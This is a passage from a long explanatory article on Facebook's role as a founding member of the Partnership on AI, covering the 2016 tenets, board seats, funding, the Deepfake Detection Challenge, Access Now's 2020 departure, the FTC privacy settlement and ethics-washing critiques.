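# Facebook as a founding member of the Partnership on AI

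## The founding in September 2016 and the eight tenets

The Partnership on AI (the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society) is a US nonprofit through which companies, universities, and media and civil society organisations (such as human rights groups) try to agree on good practice for artificial intelligence. Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in New York on 28 September 2016, and Apple joined as a founding company in January 2017. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, is still a partner. Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists it among more than a hundred organisations.

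How much founding membership meant depends largely on what the companies put in writing in 2016: a press release, a website and eight short statements of principle that they called tenets.

### From private talks to a press release

Research scientists at the companies started the partnership. By their own account on the launch website, which Ciencia en Canoa's *partnership on artificial intelligence* (2016) reproduces in full, they had discussed the social effects of AI at workshops and conferences, and several of them began talking informally about a joint nonprofit earlier in 2016. Guruduth Banavar of IBM, however, told NPR that the informal talks had gone on for many years, in a report carried by WRVO as *Tech Giants Team Up To Tackle The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

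Eric Horvitz, who directed a Microsoft research lab and helped to organise the group, thought that research on the social and ethical effects of AI had fallen behind efforts to sell it. His example, in Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, was software that learns from biased data and makes biased judgements, often without its designers noticing. Public nervousness was another reason for forming the group. Horvitz complained of an "echo chamber of anxiety" about AI, according to Statt's report for The Verge, *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI*.

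The New York Times' *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared about four weeks before the launch and relied partly on unnamed participants, described an industry worried that regulators would impose rules. The companies were trying to design a "self-policing organization" but didn't yet know how it would work. Their model was the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and nongovernmental organisations deal with free expression and privacy. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, writing as mathbabe (2016), objected angrily in *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings* that outsiders couldn't know how the companies told benefit from harm, or how they would measure who got hurt. The founders partly answered her complaint by publishing their principles at the launch, but they still didn't define harm.

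They announced plans for a body that would fund and publish research under an open licence and recommend best practice on matters such as fairness, privacy, transparency and reliability. The founding companies would supply money and research resources. Parloff (2016) reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that the board would have ten seats, five for the companies and five for people from universities and nonprofits. An executive director would run the organisation day to day. Horvitz and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, served as interim co-chairs.

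Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the technique behind most recent progress in AI), held Facebook's seat. He had directed the company's AI research since December 2013 and also taught part-time at New York University. In his launch statement he said that researchers in industry "take very seriously the trust people have in us". His post was in research, but several of the tenets also apply to products.

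Facebook's users encountered AI in ordinary features. NPR's examples of everyday AI included software that detects friends in photos on social media, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Why tech giants are forming an AI coalition* named the chatbots on Facebook Messenger. The Partnership on AI later wrote, on an older version of its *About Us* page, that technologies that personalise information and make recommendations could manipulate people, deliberately or not. It named no company, but the description fits a social network's feed well.

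In the press release, reprinted in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the founders wrote that the Partnership "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016) took this to hold "for the moment at least", and Xconomy pointed out that the companies had plenty of lobbying power individually. Horvitz told Xconomy that the Partnership's research might still help regulators find the specific contexts in which AI rules would be appropriate. The Partnership has roughly kept to this position. On the older *About Us* page, its staff said it was not a lobbying organisation but offered it as a resource to policymakers, and in 2025 it contributed to the drafting of the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

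### What would break a tenet?

Horvitz told Xconomy that as the companies exchanged drafts of the tenets, he saw signs of legal review at some companies, about "the implications of the words for business". He didn't think anyone felt that the final wording was a compromise. Still, the verbs look cautious. Only one clause, on reliable technology, uses a plain "ensuring", and in most of the others the founders "seek", "strive", "work to" or "believe".

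Under the first tenet, members will seek to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible. It is hard to think of how a company could breach this, because it would have to make no attempt at all, and any company with a popular free product can cite its number of users as evidence of an attempt.

In the second tenet, the founders promise to educate and listen to the public, ask stakeholders (anyone with an interest in the matter) for feedback on "our focus", and answer their questions. "Our" most naturally refers to the Partnership, so the tenet requires little of Facebook as a company. If the Partnership met in private and answered nobody, it would breach the tenet, and outsiders could tell because the founders also promised to publish much of its discussions and results.

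The third tenet, a commitment to study and openly discuss AI's ethical, social, economic and legal implications, is more concrete. A company would seem to break it by burying its own findings about harm from its systems or by keeping outside researchers from studying those systems. It is unclear whether "open research" includes a company's internal product studies or only the work that members do together.

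The fourth tenet, which has the strongest wording in the document, says AI research and development needs to be engaged with and accountable to a broad range of stakeholders. The founders weakened it by presenting it as something they "believe" and by not saying who could demand an account or how. A company could therefore hold the belief without explaining itself to anyone.

The fifth tenet, the easiest to check, commits the Partnership to engaging with the business community and having representation from it, so that the Partnership understands the concerns of particular industries. Five of the largest technology companies in the world met that condition on the first day. No tenet guarantees nonprofits the same representation. Their half of the board is set out in the press release and, by the Partnership's later account, in its bylaws.

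Most of the substance is in the sixth tenet, under which the founders will work to maximise the benefits of AI and address its challenges in five ways.

The commitment to protect the privacy and security of individuals comes first, and it is the easiest part of the tenets to test because other people already gather the evidence. Privacy regulators publish findings, courts hear claims, and security failures have victims. Collecting personal data for an AI system without consent, or leaving data exposed after a warning, would be a breach on any fair reading. The founders wrote "working to protect", which gives a company some defense if it suffers a leak despite real precautions, but much less for a practice it chose.

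Under another tenet, the founders will strive to understand and respect the interests of all parties that AI may affect. On a social network, the interests of users, advertisers and people who appear in other users' photos conflict. A company would breach the tenet if it released a system without asking who might suffer from it. If it asked and went ahead anyway, it could still claim to have complied, because the tenet only requires it to strive.

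The members will also work to keep AI researchers and engineers socially responsible, sensitive to the effects of their work and engaged with them. Punishing an employee who raised a concern would go against this commitment. Beyond such cases, the commitment describes an attitude, which nobody can audit.

The clause on technology uses "ensuring" with no qualifier, committing members to ensuring that AI is robust, reliable and trustworthy, and operates within secure constraints. Read literally, this is the strictest of the tenets, and companies would break it all the time. Earlier that year, Microsoft had released a Twitter chatbot that quickly turned offensive, as NPR recalled when the partnership launched. The founders gave no error rate, test or technical standard, and without one the clause can't be used to distinguish a breach from an ordinary fault.

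Last, the founders oppose the development and use of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights, and will promote safeguards and technologies that do no harm. Treaties and human rights law provide an outside standard for judging this commitment. Building a system for persecution would clearly breach it, and since "opposing" is more than abstaining, a member that kept quiet while a customer built one might breach it too. SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants form partnership to promote ethical AI development* (2016) found it unclear whether the founders meant to rule out work with government surveillance authorities, or online censorship. Statt thought the clause appeared to cover automated weapons and surveillance, but couldn't see how the group would compel members to avoid such contracts.

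Sources differ on one word of this clause. Both of those reports have "international conventions *on* human rights", while Xconomy, in the same week, and the October copy of the website have "*or*". The founders may have corrected the text within days, or the reporters may have made a mistake (Statt also calls the third tenet the second). The version with "or" is broader because it also covers treaties on other subjects, such as weapons.

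The seventh tenet is another belief, that it is important for people to be able to understand and interpret how AI systems operate "for purposes of explaining the technology". The closing phrase narrows the tenet, because explaining how a technology works is a smaller task than telling a particular person why it made a decision about them. Even the smaller task was beyond the founders in many cases. Horvitz acknowledged this when he told Xconomy that the ability to explain machine reasoning was "way behind" the reasoning itself. Deploying deep learning would have breached the tenet if it had required systems to be fully explainable.

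In the eighth tenet, the founders pledge to strive for a culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers. The tenet concerns relations within the profession, and it is difficult to imagine anything short of open sabotage that would breach it.

The tenets' useful parts for judging Facebook are those on privacy and security, opposition to human rights abuses, and open research, although the scope of the last is open to argument. The part on reliability would also be useful if the members agreed on a standard.

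### Who makes the promise

The sentence that introduces the eight tenets has changed, but the tenets themselves have stayed the same, apart from the spelling of "dialogue". The introduction reads "The Partnership on AI shares the following tenets" in the October 2016 copy and in Institute for Exponential Growth's *Partnership on AI*, a copy from April 2017. On the later page, Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, it reads "Our members believe in and endeavor to uphold the following tenets".

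In the first version of the tenets, "we" could mean the Partnership, so a company could argue that they described the nonprofit's programme and not its own behaviour. The later version explicitly refers to the members, and so covers Facebook, but it also qualifies the commitment further, since a member now endeavours to uphold a promise to seek to ensure something. The change probably made the tenets a better standard for criticising members, but not a stronger obligation.

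The *Tenets* page is now in a part of the Partnership's website labelled "old". The current *About Us* page lists a mission, a vision and four values (justice, trust, respect and compassion), but no tenets. In the downloadable annual report of March 2026, however, the Partnership's staff thank the community for helping it to "uphold the tenets that guide us". The matching sentence in the web version, *Annual Report 2025*, doesn't mention tenets, but both versions describe the organisation's purpose in almost the same words as the first tenet.

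### No audit, no complaints, no expulsion

The press release and the launch website do not provide for auditing members, requiring them to report on their own conduct, handling complaints or expelling anyone. The founders did promise to be open about the Partnership's own meetings and results and to fund objective outside studies of best practice, but neither promise is a check on whether Facebook protects privacy. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) mentions new models of "accountability" but does not describe one.

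According to the public account in Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the bylaws require equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors, and the board approves every new partner. The account does not explain how the board might remove a partner, though the bylaws themselves could contain more.

Reporters noticed the gap on the first day, and the founders didn't dispute it. Banavar acknowledged to NPR that the group couldn't stop rogue uses of AI, and NPR in effect called its purpose advisory. Statt reported that when journalists asked whether the companies meant to govern the field themselves, Suleyman answered, "We’re really not here to serve those kinds of functions." Members would learn from one another what was working and what wasn't. That is reasonable for competitors, who may well speak more freely when they face no penalty, but it is quite different from the self-policing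 organisation described four weeks earlier.

Many in the field were nonetheless pleased. The philosopher Nick Bostrom found it encouraging that the industry had taken the initiative, and the president of the Association for Computing Machinery said the project "could not come at a better time". These endorsements deserve limited weight, because the Partnership had asked members of the AI community for comment (Conn, 2016, *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*).

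Academic critics later made a more general argument about the lack of enforcement. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) argues that signing a code without clear and enforceable obligations requires no sacrifice from developers and can benefit them immediately. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of 21 sets of guidelines, goes further, arguing that industry codes serve to persuade legislators that companies can govern themselves and that no specific laws are necessary. The worry about regulators in the New York Times report fits that argument, while Horvitz's offer to help find where rules belong counts against it, at least as a description of his own motives. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), which names the Partnership, is less critical. It acknowledges that such principles may reduce discrimination and give lawmakers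 ideas, but finds them non-binding and often too abstract to guide anyone.

The Partnership has since moved somewhat closer to its critics' position. In its *How We Work*, staff promised to publish regular reports on progress in partners' practice, for public accountability. It went further for its tenth anniversary in 2026, stating in *Progress Through Partnership* that responsible AI requires "not just commitments, but evidence that they’re being kept". It plans a public hub where organisations post their actions and results, and a yearly report on whether those actions have had real effects. The hub "invites" organisations to contribute, so companies can omit information they want to hide.

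## Facebook's board seat, funding and first joint project from 2017

The founders set no penalty for breaking a tenet, so Facebook and the Partnership could influence each other only through a board seat, a yearly gift and joint work. The seat gave Facebook a say in the Partnership's direction but not in its findings. Facebook's funding is harder to judge because the Partnership publishes totals, not what each founding company gave.

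### What a founding company's director can do

Facebook held one of twelve seats on the Partnership's board. The founders had planned a board of ten, but Apple joined in late January 2017 and sent Tom Gruber, a co-founder of the company behind the voice assistant Siri. That made six company seats, one of which Google and DeepMind share, taking yearly turns. The bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-company directors, so the Partnership recruited six from civil society, universities and philanthropy. They joined the board with Gruber, according to THE Journal's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017).

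The Partnership on AI says its directors oversee the organisation and its finances, approve its overall research and strategy, and vote on applications from new partners. According to its tax return for 2024, they also set the chief executive's salary. They may not decide the substance or outcome of a project. The Partnership says this is because directors shouldn't be able to dictate research or recommendations, even when these don't suit "the profit interests of founding companies".

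The rule protects findings much better than it protects the choice of subject. If the staff wrote a report criticising how social networks rank posts, Facebook's director would have no formal right to change it. But a year earlier, the same director could have helped decide whether the research plan should cover ranking at all. Outsiders are unlikely to notice a study that the board never approved.

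The board has six company directors and six nonprofit directors, so the companies can't outvote the nonprofits. The public account doesn't give the voting rule, but if the board decides by simple majority, either group could block any proposal by voting together. Facebook alone could neither outvote the nonprofits nor block a proposal. A standing bloc of companies is also less likely because Facebook's fellow founders were mostly its competitors.

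The Partnership on AI also has a conflict-of-interest policy. Its 2024 tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, states that directors must disclose any financial interest in a transaction the board is considering. That would cover a contract with a director's employer, but as described, the policy wouldn't obviously cover a director whose employer simply stood to lose from a line of research.

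Unlike most partners, Facebook had a guaranteed place in these discussions from the start. The Partnership had 128 partners by the end of 2024, and few of them had a director on the board. But Facebook's advantage shrank as the board grew. In 2024 the Partnership added six directors, including people from Microsoft, Capital One and the Ford Foundation. The Partnership's *Our Team* page, which predates the changes of August 2025, lists eighteen directors. Nine come from companies, among them Intel and OpenAI, and nine from elsewhere, if the BBC counts as a nonprofit. The Partnership seems to have kept to its rule on equal numbers, and Meta's share of the board had fallen to one in eighteen.

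### LeCun, Quiñonero Candela, Pineau

LeCun held the seat until November 2018, when Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him. Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* announced the change, along with Jerremy Holland's replacement of Gruber in Apple's seat. The founding companies' directors serve limited terms "on behalf of their institutions", so the seat belonged to Facebook.

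The tax returns give a slightly different date. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, which collects the organisation's Forms 990 (the yearly public returns of US nonprofits), lists Quiñonero Candela as a director in the return for 2017 and doesn't mention LeCun. The return is probably the less reliable source, because it also lists Holland for 2017, and Holland later dated his service to 2018. The preparer may have used the board as it stood at the time of filing.

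The change gave the seat to someone who had worked more closely on Facebook's products. LeCun ran research, while Quiñonero Candela had built the Applied Machine Learning team, whose platform ran all the AI in those products, and had since turned to the ethics of AI. This background made him better suited to the board, because the Partnership's tenets cover the use of AI as well as its study. In his statement on joining, he wrote of the risks of relying on AI for decisions "by a judge, a doctor or a recruiter". He did not include an example of a decision that Facebook's own systems made about its users.

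He appears in every return through the one for 2021. Joelle Pineau, a managing director of Meta AI and a professor at McGill University, began her term in October 2022, according to Partnership on AI's *Distinguished International Leaders in Responsible AI and Tech Equity*. Her appointment returned the seat to a research manager. It isn't clear who, if anyone, represented Meta in the first nine months of 2022.

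Pineau rose higher in the Partnership than either of her predecessors, at least after its start-up phase. On 4 October 2023 the Partnership on AI (2023) announced that she and Jatin Aythora of the BBC would be vice chairs under Holland, who succeeded Horvitz of Microsoft as chair. The chair thus passed from one founding company to another. The announcement describes the directors as "expert volunteer advisors", although under the governance rules they approve strategy and are accountable for the organisation's affairs.

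In spring 2025, Pineau said she would leave Meta, according to an Associated Press story in Business Standard, *Meta's AI research head Joelle Pineau to step down after eight years*. She said her last day would be 30 May, according to The Jerusalem Post.

The Partnership on AI doesn't appear to have replaced Pineau with another director from Meta. Eleven weeks after her last day, it announced three new directors and three departures. DeepMind and IBM each lost one director and gained another. The third new director, Christina Colclough, runs an organisation concerned with workers' rights. The announcement mentions neither Pineau nor Meta, and the notices in the Partnership's *Workstream*, which run to February 2026, include no Meta appointment. In its annual report for 2025, the Partnership welcomes only Colclough and Helen King of Google DeepMind to the board.

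The leadership changed again in 2026, when Aythora became chair and the Partnership on AI appointed Premkumar Natarajan of Capital One and Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab, as vice chairs. None of the three comes from a founding company. Holland, whose term had ended, became chair emeritus. The announcement doesn't mention Pineau, who had been the other vice chair.

Meta's seat seems most likely to be vacant. Meta may have filled it without an announcement, or Pineau may have stayed on in her own right, but both seem unlikely because the Partnership usually publicises new directors and she had served on Meta's behalf. If the seat is vacant, Meta has remained a partner while losing, or giving up, the main formal privilege of a founder. The *Our Team* page still lists Pineau as vice chair, but it also lists the three directors who left in August 2025, so it isn't good evidence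 against a vacancy.

### The money

The six founding companies funded the Partnership's start with multi-year grants, according to its governance page. Every company that joins as a partner also makes a yearly charitable contribution. The page lists no amounts for either, so it's unclear whether Meta gives the same yearly amount as a much smaller firm.

"Primary corporate funding" always takes the form of general operating support, a donation that the Partnership may spend on anything. The stated purpose of this rule is to keep corporate funders from gaining undue influence over the agenda or particular programmes. A company can't use its main gift to buy a study it likes, but it can still give less the next year if it dislikes the work as a whole, and staff who depend on renewals will know that without being told.

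The word "primary" also allows other gifts. In December 2024, the Partnership and Microsoft launched a fund for a new group of AI experts, which sounds like money for a particular purpose. That isn't necessarily improper, but the rule on general support evidently doesn't cover all the money companies give.

ProPublica's collection of the returns gives the totals for each year:

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
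|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | $7,453,964 | $828,215 | $6,625,749 |
| 2018 | $10,248,956 | $2,988,025 | $13,886,680 |
| 2019 | $6,144,178 | $7,247,495 | $12,783,363 |
| 2020 | $7,720,140 | $8,483,594 | $12,019,909 |
| 2021 | $6,018,330 | $8,477,867 | $9,560,372 |
| 2022 | $6,581,231 | $8,001,974 | $8,139,629 |
| 2023 | $6,455,261 | $8,001,683 | $6,593,207 |
| 2024 | $9,023,889 | $8,372,133 | $7,244,963 |

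In its first two years the Partnership took in $17.7 million and spent $3.8 million. The founders' multi-year grants probably explain much of the difference. It then ran a deficit five years in a row, using up more than half of its reserves, and returned to a surplus in 2024. It ended that year with enough money to cover about ten months of spending. Its finances aren't desperate, but losing several large donors would strain them fairly quickly.

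The Partnership seems never to have published how much of this funding came from Facebook. The figure is not in its governance account, its 2024 tax return or its annual reports for 2024 and 2025. US law allows public charities to keep donors' names out of the public copies of their returns. Some donors disclose their own grants. Ford Foundation's *Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society* records a grant of $400,000 in August 2023 and an increase of $150,000 in July 2025.

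According to Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report*, 80% of revenue that year came from companies, 14% from philanthropy and 6% from other sources. If those percentages refer to the total income of $9,023,889 on the tax return, companies gave about $7.2 million altogether, and Meta can't have given more than that.

The true figure must be far lower, because Meta would have reached the ceiling only if no other company gave anything. The 80% may also be wrong, since the report prints the same three percentages, 80, 14 and 6, for the Partnership's spending, and someone may have copied one set over the other. Even then the ceiling wouldn't rise much, because all donors together contributed $8.4 million.

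Another part of the 2024 return gives a tighter limit over a longer period. To qualify as a public charity, the Partnership has to show that it doesn't rely too heavily on a few donors. Its support over the five years from 2020 to 2024 totaled $35.0 million, and the threshold is 2% of that, about $701,000. The Partnership subtracts whatever each donor gave above the threshold, except for gifts from government bodies and other publicly supported charities. These excess amounts totaled about $15.0 million.

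In the extreme case that Meta was the only donor above the threshold, it would have given $15.7 million over the five years, or about $3.1 million a year. If the six founding companies had given equal amounts and nobody else had crossed the threshold, each would have given about $3.2 million, or $640,000 a year. This is only an illustration, because the companies may have given very different amounts and some foundations may have crossed the threshold too. But a yearly gift in the hundreds of thousands of dollars seems more plausible than one of several million.

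By the same calculation, the Partnership's larger donors supplied at least 45% of all its gifts in those years.

The share of its revenue that came from companies then fell. The Partnership on AI reports that in 2025, 53% came from companies and 47% from philanthropy. It gives no total, so the change is hard to interpret. If total revenue had stayed at the 2024 level, corporate money would have dropped from about $7.2 million to $4.8 million. If corporate money had held steady, total revenue would have had to rise to about $13.6 million.

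### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

The partners first met in Berlin in 2017, and the Partnership set up its first working groups in 2018, on fairness, safety, labour and the social effects of AI. The first large joint project that Facebook led was the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest to build software that could tell real videos from ones in which AI had altered a person's face or voice.

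Facebook announced the contest in September 2019 and committed more than $10 million to it. It also produced more than 100,000 clips for entrants to train and test their systems on. It hired consenting actors for the clips rather than using its users' videos, which was a sensible way to respect the tenet on privacy.

The Partnership oversaw the challenge through a steering committee on AI and media integrity, which it formed in 2019. It now dates the start of its work in this field to the challenge, which it undertook with the BBC and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video. Facebook was also on the committee, so it helped oversee a contest that it had paid for and supplied with data. The rule that keeps directors out of project decisions wouldn't prevent this, because a company can take part in a project through staff who aren't directors.

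The rule on general operating support also did not apply to money that Facebook spent itself. Facebook committed more to this one contest than the Partnership's total 2019 income of $6.1 million, so most of that money almost certainly never passed through the Partnership's accounts. A founding company could influence the joint agenda much more by paying for a project directly than through its yearly gift.

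The contest closed in the spring of 2020 after 2,114 participants had submitted more than 35,000 models. In the results Facebook published that June, the best model on the public test videos was right 82.56% of the time. Facebook also ran the models on 10,000 videos that the entrants had never seen. Selim Seferbekov's model, which had placed fourth on the public videos, won that test with 65.18% accuracy.

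Guessing would score 50% on a set with as many real videos as fakes, so the winning model was better than chance but far too inaccurate to moderate a social network by itself. The drop of about 17 points between the two top scores suggests that many entrants had tuned their models to quirks of the public videos. These results are for the detectors and fakes of 2020 and don't show how well current systems perform.

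The challenge was a real contribution to open research, and Facebook deserves some credit for publishing the weaker score next to the stronger one. The Partnership's later framework for synthetic media came out of the same line of work as the steering committee's.

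## Access Now's departure in 2020 and the case that membership changed little

Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in 2020 because it had not seen membership change how companies behaved. Responding shortly afterward, in October, the Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, cited Facebook's deepfake contest as a sign that membership was changing their behavior. Facebook had published the contest's results four months earlier.

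Access Now had been a partner for seventeen months when it left in 2020. It was one of nine organisations welcomed in Partnership on AI's *New Partners To Strengthen Global Community of Practice* (2019). Access Now hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It wrote that ethical principles could only be a first step, and that governments also had to enforce existing law and develop new, binding safeguards. The Partnership's founders had not provided for accountability mechanisms, so Access Now was likely to be disappointed unless the Partnership changed considerably.

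### The letter and the reply

In its letter of 13 October 2020, Access Now complained first of "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" within the Partnership, but gave no example. The headcount is some evidence against this, because nonprofits made up 52 of the 98 partners in the Partnership on AI report for that year, and people from outside the companies held half the board's seats. But civil society groups could still have had little influence over decisions. The complaint is plausible because Access Now had taken part in the discussions, but it is hard for anyone who hadn't to test.

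The group also wrote that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", or that the Partnership got them to consult civil society systematically. This is the most serious point in the letter, but Access Now was reporting what it had observed as one member in about a year, not claiming that no company had changed. It named no company, so it was not accusing Facebook in particular.

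Access Now's remaining reasons were that its aims differed from the Partnership's. It wrote that members disagreed so widely that the Partnership's publications were of little use to it. It wanted human rights impact assessments and firm limits on the use of AI, including an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance. It accepted that the Partnership could not adopt these positions. The Partnership sought consensus among members that included Amazon, which sold facial recognition, so it was unlikely to endorse a ban. If Access Now had left over this difference in aims alone, its departure would be little evidence of whether companies had changed.

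Lyons told VentureBeat that moving industry practice "takes a lot of time" and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She saw early results in "incremental choices" by corporate members, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in the deepfake contest. She also mentioned work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies involved. The Partnership had published an educational resource on facial recognition but had taken no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Lyons said it chose its subjects case by case, according to where it could have the most impact.

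Her plea for patience is reasonable for changes to products, but companies could have started consulting civil society within months. The deepfake contest is a weak example of changed behaviour. Facebook paid for research into detecting fakes that other people made, which it had good reason to want anyway, without giving up anything in its own business. Access Now hadn't named the companies that failed to change, and Lyons wouldn't name most of those that had, so readers couldn't check either account, though they could check Facebook's public record.

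### The 2019 privacy order

In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order. The penalty was the largest any company had faced for violating consumers' privacy, but it was less than five weeks of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing, according to MPR News' *FTC fines Facebook $5B, adds oversight for privacy mishaps* (2019), so the charges remain allegations.

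Most of them concern general data handling that doesn't depend on AI. The FTC alleged that Facebook gave app developers the personal data of users' friends, even when those friends had chosen stricter settings, and that it often based its enforcement against developers on whether it profited from those developers. It also alleged that Facebook collected phone numbers for a security feature without disclosing that it used them for advertising.

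One charge directly concerns AI. Facebook's facial recognition setting, Tag Suggestions, was on by default for tens of millions of users. According to the FTC, Facebook's April 2018 data policy misled them by suggesting that they would have to opt in.

Much of the alleged conduct, such as the privacy settings from 2012, took place before the Partnership was founded in 2016, so the Partnership can't be blamed for it. But the FTC alleged that Facebook kept sharing the data of users' friends until at least June 2018, and Facebook released its disputed facial recognition policy about a year and a half after endorsing the tenets. If the allegations are right, this later conduct conflicts with the members' pledge to work to protect individuals' privacy. The facial recognition charge is more damaging under the tenets because it involves AI and wording that Facebook chose while it was a member.

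The settlement also shows how much more a regulator can demand than the Partnership could. Facebook had to review the privacy effects of every new or modified product and create an independent privacy committee on its board. It had to get users' express consent before using facial recognition in ways that materially exceeded what it had told them. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had to certify compliance every quarter and would face civil and criminal penalties if he certified falsely. He promised "a completely new standard for our industry", according to the Washington Examiner's *FTC slaps Facebook with $5B fine over privacy missteps*. The settlement is good evidence for Access Now's belief in binding safeguards, but weaker evidence that the Partnership had failed, because nobody had given the Partnership the job of policing Facebook.

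### The responsible AI team

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who succeeded LeCun on the Partnership's board, also led Facebook's responsible AI team. Karen Hao investigated that team for MIT Technology Review in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (2021). She doesn't mention the Partnership, but she examines closely what the Partnership's main contact inside Facebook was able to do there. Unlike most of the FTC's charges, her findings are about AI.

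Facebook's engineers used machine learning to rank posts. They tried each new model on a small share of users and discarded it if it reduced engagement (likes, comments, shares) too much. Hao reports that the models that did best on this test also favoured controversy, misinformation and extremism. In a 2016 internal presentation, a Facebook researcher said that 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to the company's own recommendation tools. A task force set up in 2017 found that reducing polarisation would mean losing some engagement. Facebook did not adopt most of the task force's proposals, some of which the task force itself had described as "antigrowth".

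Quiñonero Candela started his team in April 2018 with a broad brief to examine how Facebook's algorithms affected society. That September, three weeks after Donald Trump accused technology companies of bias against conservatives, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela and made AI bias the team's top priority. The team built up Fairness Flow, a tool that lets engineers compare a model's accuracy for different groups of users. Bias was also a real problem. The US housing department later alleged that Facebook's algorithms inferred users' race and used it to choose who saw housing ads. But product teams didn't have to use Fairness Flow. And after Facebook gave Hao a full list of its other work on misinformation, hate speech and polarisation, she concluded that no team had a mandate to change the recommendation systems to limit misinformation.

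Facebook disputed much of this. A spokesperson said the company had built the team "because it was the right thing to do", not to protect growth or prepare for regulation, and that the work on ranking was spread among teams with the right expertise. Hao also reported a former researcher's account that policy staff had blocked a medical misinformation detector because it affected conservatives more than liberals. A policy team spokesperson said that cases other newspapers had reported earlier were individual instances that the press had mischaracterised, but wouldn't comment on the record about retraining misinformation models.

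Hao's larger thesis, that Zuckerberg's desire for growth explains everything the company does, is an interpretation, and many of her sources were anonymous. Facebook also acted on the problem in some ways. In late 2018 Zuckerberg acknowledged that posts close to breaking the rules attracted the most engagement, and he promised to show them to fewer people. Hao's narrower finding about mandates is stronger, because she checked it against the company's own list.

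Facebook did fairly well on the part of the tenet about understanding the interests of those affected, since its researchers had studied the harm for years. But its record to 2021 on respecting those interests is poor, because leaders repeatedly turned down remedies that would have reduced engagement.

Access Now's observation fits Facebook reasonably well, although nobody can know how the company would have behaved outside the Partnership. Facebook did respond to outside pressure. It began a two-year civil rights audit, and Quiñonero Candela consulted civil rights experts and moral philosophers. But Hao traces these efforts to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had taken the data of tens of millions of users.

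### Ethics in place of law

Some critics think that bodies like the Partnership serve to keep legislators away. Rodrigo Ochigame argued this in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), after fourteen months as a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, a partner since the Partnership's early years. He argued that governments can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that don't hurt profits much, or restrict or ban it. In his view, companies tend to support the first two options and oppose the third, and talk of "ethical AI" helps them by turning a dispute over whether to use a technology into a question of how to remove its bias. One of his examples was Fairness Flow, which Facebook announced in May 2018, two months after the Cambridge Analytica story broke.

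His evidence about the Partnership comes from a dispute over bail in California. A state bill would abolish cash bail and expand the use of algorithms that score the risk of releasing someone before trial. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on the bill, writing that "there is room to impact this legislation". This may not have been lobbying in the legal sense, but it is in tension with the founders' assurance that they did not intend to lobby.

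Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the draft treated risk scores as a technical problem that better data could solve. They urged Joichi Ito, the lab's director, to leave the Partnership. Ito privately agreed with part of the criticism and complained to a financier that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab stayed. According to Ochigame, Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed in January 2019 how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though both said they had started with better intentions. Neither responded to Ochigame's requests for comment.

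Ochigame's account is more valuable than most criticism of the Partnership because he was present and quotes the emails. But Facebook has no part in it, and it doesn't show that companies dictated the statement. Staff wrote the draft, and Ochigame points out that none of the major member firms sold pretrial risk tools. After the criticism, staff also added that many experts believe nobody should be detained on a score alone without an individual hearing. Ochigame, who had volunteered with a prison abolition group, called this a "meek concession". The Partnership's later report on risk tools set ten minimum requirements and found that no existing tool met all of them. That is a fairly severe verdict, although a list of requirements implies that a better tool might be acceptable.

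Scholars have made the same charge with less evidence. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* names Facebook among the Partnership's companies and calls the Partnership "exemplary" of ethics that calms critics while the criticised practices continue. It argues that companies can point to their membership whenever they want to stifle demands for regulation, but gives no example of Facebook doing so. It also observes that Facebook had published no systematic AI guidelines of its own by 2019. If so, the Partnership's tenets were probably the fullest statement of AI principles that the company had endorsed, which made them more useful both to its reputation and to its critics.

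*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* argues against leaving human rights to self-regulation and repeats another scholar's warning about "ethics washing". A chapter in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) applies a similar argument to Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions, and predicts that the board will shield the company from courts and legislators. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) finds that the Partnership's civil society members "do not appear to have significant influence". However, its evidence is Access Now's letter, so it doesn't independently confirm the letter's claims.

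Membership gave Facebook little protection from regulators, if that was what it hoped for. By the end of 2019, the FTC had imposed its penalty, and San Francisco and three other US cities had banned facial recognition. The Partnership may have softened or delayed other laws, but none of these critics identifies one.

### The case for staying

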